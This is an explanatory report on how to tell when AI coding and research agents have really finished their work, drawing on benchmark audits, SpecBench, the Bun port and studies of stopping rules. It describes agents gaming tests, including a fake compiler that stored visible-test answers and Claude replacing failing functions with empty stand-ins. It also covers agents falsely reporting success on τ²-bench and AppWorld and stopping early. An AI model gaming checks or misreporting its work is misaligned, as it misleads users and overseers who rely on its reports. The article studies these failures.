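An agent can also pass a flawed test because it has seen the answer. SWE-bench uses public code, which model developers also use for training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the issue didn't explicitly request. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from Django's release notes. Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the username bug and its fix, including the line numbers, from the problem's ID alone. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer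 benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI, a research organisation, now labels its SWE-bench Verified page "Flawed".

OpenAI has since withdrawn its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. After agents investigated the flagged tasks, a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of all public tasks). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken (34.1%), and OpenAI estimates that the true share is about 30%. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so more may be broken.

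As before, many of the flaws were tests that demanded unstated details or descriptions that left out or misstated a requirement. The audit also found tests that checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The agents judged this the main flaw in 4.1% of all tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. The best models had scored 80.3% on this benchmark. Even by the agents' lower count, about 23% of tasks had flaws that could cause a correct solution to fail, so those models must have passed some of the flawed tasks.

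The mismatch arises because programmers usually write a test to confirm one particular change, and they already know what it looks like. Much of what they know about the request may be in a long discussion that the agent never sees. A company that turns its old tickets and tests into tasks for an agent will have the same problem. When a change fails such a test, someone should check whether the behaviour is wrong or only a name differs before telling the agent to try again.

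### When tests accept work that maintainers wouldn't

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems and decide whether they would merge them. The study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), covered 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, by five models, and 265 of these had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's 12 projects. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written a change.

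Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also asked them to review 47 of the original human solutions. The projects had already merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only about 68%. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The adjusted merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark's pass rate. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. METR concludes that roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not be merged, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

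Many of the rejections were about code quality, such as wordy code or disregard for the project's conventions. Others were for more serious problems. Some changes broke other code, and some didn't fix the reported problem, although every test had passed. Missing finishing touches don't explain the whole gap. Even when METR also counted changes that maintainers rated as more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models scored only about half as well as they did on the tests.

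METR helped the agents by removing leftover debugging files and asking the maintainers to overlook missing tests. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the work. METR thinks better instructions and feedback could solve many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study covers only 95 issues. Its newest model is Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the rates could be quite different for current models.

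METR also looked for correct work that the tests had rejected. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes, covering 27 issues, and found valid ones for only one issue (3.7%, a rough estimate given the small sample). The apparent conflict with OpenAI's audit arises because the two measured different things. OpenAI checked whether a correct solution could fail the tests, using problems that a strong model often failed, while METR checked whether changes that had actually failed were valid.

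If a project requires review, a change that has passed the tests is ready to be reviewed, but it isn't finished until somebody accepts it. The reviewer has to judge whether the change solves the reported problem or only the example in the test, whether it touches anything it shouldn't, and whether the next programmer will understand it. The request can cover some of this by including the project's style rules, the tests the agent should add and an instruction to remove temporary files. The rest requires judgement, and the 68% figure shows that competent people sometimes judge the same change differently, so whoever sets the task should decide in advance whose approval counts.

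### Visible tests and held-out tests

SWE-bench hides its tests, but agents in ordinary projects can usually see the tests and may write code to fit them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on 30 programming tasks, with reference versions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

For each task, the agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests that each tried one feature. A held-out set, which the agent never saw, combined those features. In the database task, for example, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a held-out test did both in one query. The specification told the agent that people would use the features together. Zhao and colleagues then computed a gap for each finished program:

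Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests the program passes, and s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 35 percentage points.

Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points. Gaps tended to be smaller for stronger models and larger for longer programs. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines, but program size predicts the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21 (1 would be a perfect fit).

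Four of the programs show how differently a high visible score can come about:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| A "C compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests | 97% | 0% |
| A genuine C compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% |
| A database whose features work only one at a time | 100% | 35% |
| Claude's C Compiler, built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% |

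The run that produced the fake compiler had also produced a genuine one, but the search program chose between versions by visible score alone, so it kept the fake. Such deliberate exploits were rare, and the database is more typical. The agent had written separate code for each feature, and the pieces didn't share the information they needed when a query combined features. Zhao and colleagues call any gap "reward hacking", a term for scoring well on a measure without achieving what it stands for. The term is harsh for the database, which looks more like incomplete engineering than an attempt to cheat.

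Showing the agent more tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, though this result is tentative because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. On the C compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed. Extra tests seem to help when the agent could have done the work but had no sign that it mattered, but not much when the work is too hard for it.

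Claude's C Compiler is the most instructive of the four, because its developers had used an established suite of more than 900 test programs, and it passed them all. It also handled most valid programs in SpecBench correctly. But a C compiler must reject invalid programs, and this one accepted code that gave three numbers to a function that takes two. The developers' suite contained only valid programs, so nobody had tested for this. Invalid programs made up 61 of SpecBench's 299 held-out tests and caused almost all of the failures. Another 150 held-out tests came from that same suite, so the compiler's 83.3% score probably overstates how well it handles new tests.

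### A feature list that starts with everything failing

A project that lasts for days has hundreds of things to finish, and an agent can't reliably keep track of them from memory. The model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so a long project has to be split into sessions. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares agents to engineers working in shifts, where each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. (A harness is the runtime, instructions and files that support the agent.)

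Anthropic's solution was to keep the count in a file. In the first session, the agent turned the request into a list of features, each with steps for testing it. According to ZenML's summary of the project, *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, and the agent initially marked them all as failing. Another summary, also called *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, gives a sample entry in which the "new chat" button has to open a fresh conversation. The test starts with opening the main page and clicking the button. According to Anthropic, the agent built one feature at a time in later sessions.

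Marking every feature as failing means that a feature nobody has worked on counts as unfinished. An agent that opens a half-built website might mistake it for a complete one, but that mistake is harder to make when the file shows 140 features still failing. This matters because some models tend to stop early. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks prematurely as it approached the limit of the text it could hold. It also warns that workarounds for such habits can become outdated as models improve.

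In this design, a feature counts as complete when the agent that built it marks it complete in a file. Agents often did this after testing a piece of the code by itself, without trying the feature as a user would. A button might do nothing when clicked, for example, even though the function behind it passes its test. The agent also wrote the list of features, so if it forgot one, every item on the list could pass and the website would still be incomplete. A person who reads the list before work begins can catch some omissions with little effort. In Anthropic's later design, a separate evaluator did the testing.

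### The Bun port

When Jarred Sumner moved Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust, he didn't have to rely on a list that an agent had written. Bun runs and tests JavaScript code outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, and memory errors kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler detects many such errors before a program runs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used up to 64 Claude agents at a time to translate the whole program in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this isn't an independent account.

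The agents worked through a series of lists:

1. They translated all 1,448 Zig files into Rust. At this point none of it worked.
2. They fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time.
3. They fixed the crashes that appeared when they ran each of Bun's commands.
4. They fixed the failing tests. In the automated test system, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and a few days later the whole suite passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

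After the translation, the agents identified the remaining work from compiler errors, crashes and failing tests. An agent couldn't close an item just by marking it as done, but it could still shorten a list without doing the work. When Sumner asked for every part to compile, Claude cleared the errors by replacing the functions that had them with empty stand-ins. Sumner then told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of comments to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

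For most changes, one agent wrote the code and at least two others reviewed it in separate sessions, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. The reviewers found faults in code that had compiled without errors, including one that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read a lot of the code himself, with the Zig and Rust versions side by side.

Sumner's proof of completion was the existing test suite, which on one Linux system contains 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million individual checks. The team didn't skip or delete any tests, and Sumner confirmed by hand that they were really running. He then tried some commands himself and merged the port. Merging committed the team to the Rust version, but he wasn't yet confident enough to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of security review and fed the program very large numbers of generated inputs.

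Sumner lists 19 regressions that the port introduced, all since fixed. In one, the Rust version used a temporary number instead of the correct one, which cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit, which made Bun crash. In another, a necessary step ran in the version that developers use for testing but was missing from the release version. The port also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version.

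Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed in July that his copy of Claude Code contained it. At that time, Bun had released the Rust version only as a preview.

### How far an existing test suite can carry the work

Despite these failures, there is still a good case for using tests as a standard of completion. A test suite gives nearly the same result each time, unlike METR's maintainers, and an agent can run it thousands of times. No team of reviewers could have checked 60,000 cases after each round of changes to Bun.

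An existing test suite is arguably more useful in a port than in new work, because the old program defines what the new one should do. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against the Rust version without changes. Programmers call a suite designed for this kind of use a conformance suite, which Willison defines as one that can test different implementations of the same standard. A new feature has no old program to consult, so somebody has to write the tests from the request, and if the request leaves something out, the tests probably will too.

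The Bun port supports this reply. For several days, 64 agents worked toward passing the same tests, and the result was good enough for Claude Code to use a month later. Agents did much worse on SpecBench's tasks, where they built programs from a specification and a few dozen tests. But the comparison isn't fair, because Bun is a single project that also had an expert in charge, a stronger model, several reviewers for each change and about $165,000 to spend on the model. Nobody has shown how the port would have turned out with only the tests.

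Claude's C Compiler also shows that an old and respected test suite can have a large gap. A million checks didn't catch Bun's file-name limit. In a port, developers can at least look for such gaps with little effort by running the old and new programs on the same inputs, including invalid and very large ones, and comparing the results. The comparison should use the version that customers will get.

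Tests take little effort to run, but OpenAI needed at least six engineers per problem to find out which of its tests were sound, after three engineers had already approved each one. For a port, earlier programmers have usually done most of this checking, and years of use have exposed many of the bad tests. Tests for a new feature have not been through this, so the person who asks for the feature should read them as carefully as the code and try the feature before accepting it.

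## Research: when the evidence is enough

A research agent rarely has a check as clear as a coding agent's tests or the payment record that shows whether a support agent's refund went through. It can always search again, and the next page might contradict what it has read so far. The person who sets the task therefore has to decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on the kind of answer they want and how they plan to use it.

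### Three kinds of research task

A research task is easiest to finish when its question has one short answer that is easy to check. BrowseComp, a test for agents that search the web, consists of 1,266 such questions. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how the question writers started with the answer. They picked a person, place or thing, chose properties that together identify it, and asked for the thing that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived TV series from the 1990s whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than 30 years. The writers made sure that another person couldn't answer each question within ten minutes.

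Finding the series may take a long time, but once the agent has a candidate, it can look up the cast and check each property. If they all match, it has a good reason to stop. But a second series might also match, and an agent that finds no candidate gets no sign that it should give up.

A cited report has no definite stopping point, because the agent could always add another topic or a better source. Someone who asks for a brief on a market wants it to cover what matters and back its statements with sources, but two good analysts given that request would write different briefs.

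The third kind of task is to reproduce a published result or produce a new one. A reproduction can be checked against the original, though someone must decide how close is close enough and what to do if the original data are missing. A new result has nothing to match, so experts have to judge whether it is correct, original and worth having.

### Four rules for ending a search

One option is to list what the search has to find and stop once the agent has found everything on it. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built for Salesforce that works this way. The system breaks the request into questions before it searches, because early results can steer the research towards whatever is easy to find. The agent assigned to each step then lists what it needs to find. For a customer's organisational structure, that might be the relevant teams, the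 key roles and who makes the decisions. The agent searches until it judges that it has everything.

*Explore Before Committing* (2026) applies a similar rule to several agents that search in parallel. A model lists the candidate answers they found and checks each against every condition in the question. Where the agents disagree, it compares how direct their evidence is and how reliable their sources are. It must then either give a final answer or request another round of searching, stating which conditions are still open and what evidence to look for next.

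A list works well if it is complete and each item sets a clear standard. But an agent can fill an item with a weak source, and, as with the coding agent's feature list, nothing in the list shows that an item is missing. In both of these systems, a model also decides whether the evidence is enough, so the list makes that judgement more specific but doesn't replace it.

An agent can also stop when new sources no longer change the answer. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026) tested this on studies of medical tests in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*. They wanted to know whether a test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, was above 75%. After each relevant study, they updated the estimate and its margin of error, and stopped once the whole range was either above or below 75%.

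Across 135 such questions, the early decision agreed with the decision from all the evidence 92.6% of the time. On average, the method left 74% of the documents unread and found only 41.5% of the relevant ones. So a search can settle a yes-or-no question without finding everything, though about one decision in 14 would have been different with all the evidence. A simpler rule, which stops when relevant documents become much rarer, left about as much unread and agreed with the full evidence 98.1% of the time. But it can't detect when the evidence is too weak for any confident answer, and Fletcher and Stevenson's method was much better at continuing in those cases.

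A web search seldom produces a number with a margin of error, so an agent has to judge whether more searching would change its answer. Ten pages may agree only because nine copied the first. The agent may also have searched mainly for pages that support its answer. *DoGBench* (2026), which tests how well agents write software documentation, cites research in which language models tended to seek examples that supported their first hypothesis and struggled to withdraw an inference when new evidence contradicted it.

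A searcher can also stop when the next search is worth less than it costs. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, turn this into a formula. The searcher should continue only if

ρ × V > c

Here ρ is the chance that the next document contains evidence relevant to the decision, V is the value of knowing the truth for certain, and c is the cost of reading the document.

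Take an invented patent case. A company wants to know whether someone has already published its invention. If someone has, filing would leave it £50,000 worse off than abandoning the application. If nobody has, abandoning would leave it £20,000 worse off than filing. With b as the probability that an earlier publication exists, the formula for V is

V = min(b × £50,000, (1 − b) × £20,000)

At b = 20%, V is £10,000. If the next document has a 0.1% chance (ρ) of being the earlier publication, reading it is worth at most £10. Reading it costs £5 in staff time, so the search continues. After many documents without a match, b might fall to 10% and ρ to 0.04%. Reading the next document is then worth at most £2, so the company should stop searching and file.

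Fletcher and Stevenson report that, under the costs and payoffs they chose, rules of this kind generally gave better results than rules based on the share of relevant documents found. The numbers these rules need can be hard to get. A patent office can estimate ρ from past searches, but an agent with a new question on the web can only guess it. Looking one document ahead can also mislead when evidence builds up gradually, because ten studies together might change a decision that none of them would change alone.

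The remaining option is to stop when the budget runs out. As in any agent run, this limits the cost but doesn't show that the work is done. An agent that stops this way should at least have enough money and time left to write up what it found.

A system can combine several of these rules. Allabadi and colleagues' agent splits a question into smaller ones and stops when none are left, when it reaches a limit on time or rounds, when the model rates its confidence in an answer above low, or when the model recommends stopping. The last two rules again depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

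### An exact test for a closed collection

Medical researchers have studied this problem closely because they try to find every relevant study before they recommend a treatment. In a systematic review, they run fixed searches in several databases and read the titles and abstracts of all the records, often thousands, to pick out the relevant ones. Software can put the most promising records first, and the reviewers would like to stop before they reach the end.

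Recall is the share of all relevant papers that the reviewers have found. *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) points out that reviewers can't know their recall until they have read every paper, because they don't know how many are relevant. But *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews* (Callaghan and Müller-Hansen, 2020) shows that reviewers can use a random sample of the unread papers to show that low recall is very unlikely.

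Suppose the reviewers have found 95 relevant papers, have 1,000 left to read and want a recall of at least 95%. The test works like this:

1. They work out how many missed papers would put them below the target. With five missed, recall is 95/100, or exactly 95%. With six, it is 95/101, or 94.1%. They therefore have to rule out six or more.
2. They draw unread papers at random and read them.
3. They calculate how likely it is that n random papers would include no relevant ones if six were hidden among the 1,000:

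p = (1000 − n)/1000 × (999 − n)/999 × … × (995 − n)/995

4. They stop when p falls below 5%.

After 100 papers without a relevant one, p is still 53%, and after 200 it is 26%. It first falls below the 5% limit at 393 papers, so the reviewers must read that many random papers and find none relevant before they can claim 95% recall with 95% confidence. If they find one relevant paper, they need a sample of about 520.

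When relevant papers are rare, reviewers must screen more papers to show that they have found enough. In one of Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's examples, the reviewers had found 45 of 47 relevant papers and had 5,029 papers left to screen. They had already reached 95% recall, but to show it they would have had to rule out having missed three or more relevant papers. By the same calculation, they would have had to screen nearly 3,200 of the remaining papers, chosen at random, without finding a relevant one.

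Many reviewers use a rule that takes much less reading and stop after, say, 50 irrelevant papers in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen simulated this 100 times on each of 21 datasets, and it missed the 95% target in 39% of runs. In the worst case that Callaghan and colleagues cite, about one run in twenty found 53% of the relevant papers or fewer. Random sampling missed the target in only 3.29% of runs, but it saved reviewers just 15% of the reading on average, against 41% for stopping after consecutive irrelevant papers. The formal argument doesn't account for reviewers recalculating p after every paper, but the simulations suggest that this matters little in practice.

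Even professional reviewers often don't report their stopping rule. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* covers 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody had read, and 57 of the reviews didn't say how the reviewers had decided to stop.

### Why the test doesn't work on the open web

The calculation requires a fixed collection of known size and a way to draw from it at random, and the web offers neither. A search engine returns the pages it ranks highest for a query, and no query returns a random sample of the pages the agent hasn't read. Rankings are also unstable. Allabadi and colleagues got a different order each time they submitted the same query, so they ran each query several times and used the pages that came up most often.

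An agent can still use the test if it first creates a fixed collection, for example by saving every result from a set of queries in named databases. Any recall it then reports applies only to that collection, not to papers the queries missed. Systematic reviews have the same limitation, which is why reviewers publish their search terms. For an ordinary web search, an agent can report what it searched for, where it looked and what it didn't find, but it can't claim to have found 95% of the evidence.

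### Agents that stop too early and agents that don't stop

According to *DoGBench*, the SeekBench benchmark found that search agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good results, answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *DoGBench* also cites a study, CaRT, which found that models may decide when to stop based on something superficial, such as the number of turns, without checking whether they have the decisive fact.

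Agents behave similarly when they shop. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests agents in online shops where sponsored listings and similar features steer them towards worse products. On its hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times, and each time it bought something from the first of 88 pages of results. The product met the buyer's stated requirements, but a better one was further down. An agent can stop at the first acceptable product if that is all the buyer wants, but it needs to search more widely when asked for the best.

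An agent can also mistake the end of a stage for the end of the task. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which the model Qwen3.7-Max had to carry out a whole research project. It stopped after four turns, about 65 seconds, with a hypothesis but no experiment, and wrote that it was ready for its next instruction.

Other agents keep searching when they should stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required combining two facts, ten paragraphs to search, and a limit of eight actions. In some runs the search tool was broken and returned only paragraphs about other subjects. When asked, the models called these results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered on at most 7% of questions, and usually kept searching until they ran out of actions.

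Continuing made the models miss some questions they could already have answered correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5 got a fifth useless result on 284 questions and answered only one of them on its own. When the software forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to fix the problem with instructions. When they told the smaller models about the limit on actions, most of the models' answers with a broken tool came on the last action allowed. When the limit doubled from eight to sixteen, the models waited until the sixteenth and made roughly twice as many searches, with no increase in correct answers. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt helped only partly, but a software check worked for every model. After five useless results in a row, it allowed the model only to answer.

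Most of the models in this experiment were small, and the agents searched ten paragraphs rather than the web. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the stronger models, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence, without being told to. The rule of five also serves a narrower purpose than the tests in systematic reviews. A run of useless results is a good reason to give up on a tool but weak evidence that nothing relevant remains.

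Software can also make an agent keep working. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes an outer program that restarted an agent when it tried to finish too soon. In one run, the agent had to try combinations it had skipped. It still recommended the original method, but now on the basis of a wider search.

### Rubrics for research reports

Since a report has no single right answer, researchers grade it with a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or model scores one by one. Choubey and colleagues used a checklist of 124 questions to grade sales briefings on ten customers. It measures how much of the needed information a briefing covers and how many of its answers are detailed enough to act on. With only public web search, their system, running on GPT-4.1, scored 71.9 on the second measure, while Google's research agent scored 60.0 and OpenAI's 59.7.

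They also ran a simpler version on DeepResearch Bench, a public benchmark in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, grades the reports.

| | GPT-5.1 with web search | Choubey and colleagues' system, running on GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 50.7 | 54.9 |
| Insight | 51.3 | 55.6 |
| Following instructions | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| Readability | 51.8 | 49.8 |
| Average | 51.5 | 53.4 |

The system's reports were fuller and more insightful, but they followed instructions slightly less well and were a little harder to read. After testing the system with parts removed, Choubey and colleagues concluded that the stopping conditions were a key reason for its performance.

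None of these scores involves checking whether the sources support the report. A thorough, readable report with a false figure could therefore score well. A buyer who cares about accuracy needs a separate check of the citations.

### A brief whose grader opened every source

Nowicki and Bhat (2026) include such a check in *Outcomes*, a guide from Anthropic. They asked an agent for a one-page brief on the costs and revenues of public fast-charging stations for electric cars in the United States. The brief had to cover seven topics and use at most six sources, with a short word-for-word quotation from each. A separate grader compared each draft with a rubric, and the agent revised the brief until it passed.

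The request only listed the topics, but the rubric defined what counted as covering them. For demand charges, which are utility fees based on a customer's peak use, the brief had to give a price per kilowatt or a share of operating costs. For the finances of a named charging company, it had to give the net profit or loss from the company's latest annual or quarterly report, with a citation linking to the report itself on the website of the SEC, the American financial regulator.

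For each source, the grader had to open the address, find the exact quotation on the page and decide whether it supported the claim. If a page didn't load, the grader couldn't accept a copy from another site.

| Draft | Topics that passed | What the grader rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 of 7 | The section on demand charges had no figure. The loss of the charging company EVgo came from a news site. |
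| Second | 6 of 7 | The new source for EVgo's loss was on the SEC's website, but it was a press release. |
| Third | 7 of 7 | Nothing |

The whole process took just under 13 minutes. The second rejection shows why a rubric should be precise. An instruction to use "an official source" would probably have allowed the press release, because EVgo had filed it with the regulator.

But the third draft should probably not have passed. The brief gives EVgo's 2024 loss as $126.7 million, but the quotation meant to support this is only a table heading, which contains the table's name and dates but no loss figure. The grader confirmed that the heading was on the page and marked the claim as supported. The rubric also required the latest report, and by the time of the run in May 2026, EVgo would have filed several quarterly reports covering 2025.

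The rubric's third weakness is how it checks figures. The $20 per kilowatt for demand charges seems to come from a footnote in a McKinsey article, but the quotation listed for that article is about the price of chargers and their installation. With one quotation per source, a second figure from the same page can go unchecked. A stricter rubric would require every figure to appear in a quotation from its source.

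Despite these faults, the brief was better than the first draft, and a reader can find the faults quickly because the brief lists its sources and quotations. Passing the rubric shows that the brief covers seven topics someone chose in advance. The reader still has to judge whether those are the right topics and whether other sources disagree.

### Deep Hedging: a reproduction that ends with a list of claims

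A reproduction can be finished even if part of it fails, as long as the final report says which part. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* gives an example from finance. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, and a Goal is an objective it pursues over many turns until the stated condition holds or something stops it.

The task was to reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a paper by Buehler, Gonon, Teichmann and Wood. Hedging means making trades that offset the risk of another investment. Banks traditionally calculate these trades from a mathematical model of the market. The paper examines whether a neural network can learn to make them, including when each trade has a cost.

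OpenAI gives "Reproduce Buehler et al." as an example of a weak Goal because it doesn't specify which results matter, how close the numbers have to be, or what to do about missing materials. In the better version, Codex had to attempt every headline result with the materials available and verify the outputs. Its final report had to separate what it had reproduced, what it had only approximated, what it couldn't repeat exactly, and what was still uncertain.

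OpenAI shows the full entry for only one claim, but its description of the work suggests roughly this division:

| Category | What belongs there |
|---|---|
| Reproduced | The calculations for prices and hedges, and the reference price in the Heston model, a standard model of changing market volatility |
| Approximated | Newly trained networks for the paper's hedging experiments, including those with trading costs and many assets |
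| Blocked | An exact repeat of the original training, because the paper doesn't supply the random starting values, the simulated market data or the saved networks |
| Uncertain | How far the new networks differ from the originals |

OpenAI shows one entry in full, on the claim that the network comes close to the ideal hedge when trades are free. Codex compared its own network with a reference hedge, checked the prices and redrew the paper's charts. It recorded the result as a "close approximate reproduction" and noted that the original training data weren't available.

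This is a sensible way to finish. Someone who wants to build on the paper can rely on the pricing calculations and treat the trained results with more caution. A single verdict of "reproduced" or "failed" would have hidden that difference. The missing materials were also a reason to stop, because further work would not recover the original random values.

But the Goal doesn't specify how close an approximation has to be, and OpenAI's account gives no figures for how closely the results matched. Codex also sorted the claims into categories itself. OpenAI published the case to show how to use its product and doesn't mention any outside expert who checked the categories. Setting a tolerance for each headline number before the work began would have made the "approximated" category much easier to check.

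### Finished experiments, rejected papers

In the Deep Hedging case, the agent knew which results it was looking for. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, instead gave agents questions whose answers weren't yet public, taken from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The central question of one paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and that of the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a model called TabPFN. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use and access to powerful processors. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

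The agents completed nearly all the practical work. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or invented results to make a paper look better. But the reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents settled on an answer too soon. On the personas question, the agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. On the TabPFN question, it tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on weak evidence. It then argued that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap", because a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt would fail.

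The agents had a clear warning that their work wasn't good enough. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the paper, and in about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't try a different approach. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

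The agents' completion reports disclosed the AI reviewer's verdict of "Weak Reject", so these weren't false successes. The agents knew they hadn't met their completion condition and stopped anyway. The task may have contributed to this, because it required a paper and didn't allow the agent to report that it had found no good answer. That could have encouraged the negative paper on TabPFN.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN task with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped while it still had time and money. This agent instead spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left only a few hundred dollars for writing the paper. The draft again lacked a new contribution and suitably large experiments. A rule against early stopping can keep an agent working, but here it didn't improve the agent's choice of what to work on.

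The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. The team discloses that some of its leading members already doubted that AI would soon automate AI research. It plans to test newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better.

Conference acceptance is also an unreliable standard. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. The agents' two papers were far from borderline, but as with code review, whoever sets the task should decide beforehand who will judge the work and ask those judges what evidence would convince them.

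## How reliable an agent's own report of completion is

The two research agents that stopped early disclosed that an AI reviewer had rejected their papers, but many agents give no such warning. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counted false successes, which are claims of completion that the records contradict, in two large collections of recorded runs.

### False success in customer-service tests

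The larger collection contains 9,876 runs on τ²-bench by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark had marked each run as a success or failure based on the final state of the simulated system. Advani sorted the 1,730 failures by searching the agent's last message for set phrases. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" counted as a claim of completion, and phrases such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human" counted as an admission of failure. Advani classed a failed run as a false success if the message contained only a claim, an honest failure if it contained only an admission, and ambiguous if it contained both or neither.

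| | Airline | Retail | Telecom | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,797 | 4,029 | 4,050 | 9,876 |
| Successes | 1,404 | 3,134 | 3,608 | 8,146 |
| Failures | 393 | 895 | 442 | 1,730 |
| False success, share of failures | 45% | 47% | 3% | 36% |
| Honest failure, share of failures | 38% | 28% | 79% | 44% |
| Ambiguous, share of failures | 17% | 24% | 18% | 20% |

A manual check of 200 runs agreed with 91.5% of the labels. But the phrase search doesn't test whether the action claimed in the message took place, so an agent that truthfully says it has cancelled an order can still count as a false success if it got another part of the task wrong.

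A user doesn't know which runs failed, so she needs to know how likely a claim of success is to be false, rather than what share of failures came with one. In the airline tasks, about 177 of the 393 failed runs (45%) ended with a false claim of success. If all 1,404 successful runs also ended with a claim, there were 1,581 claims, of which about 11% were false. The same calculation gives about 12% for retail and less than half a percent for telecom.

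The true airline figure is probably somewhat higher, because an agent can succeed by correctly refusing a request, without claiming completion. If only 80% of the successful runs contained a claim, about 14% of the claims were false.

The rate also depends heavily on the model. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures but 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in the runs Advani inspected, it reasoned that the action should have worked but did not check whether it had.

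### Agents that report their own status

The second collection comes from AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps for email, payments, shopping and music. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail". The other two recorded "success" every time they finished, so their reports couldn't be used to tell completed tasks from failed ones.

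Agents reported success in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status. Including the runs that succeeded, they reported success 2,014 times, so about 71% of those reports were false. These totals also imply that all 454 reports of failure were correct. When agents falsely reported success, they had often looked things up and changed nothing before reporting that they had finished.

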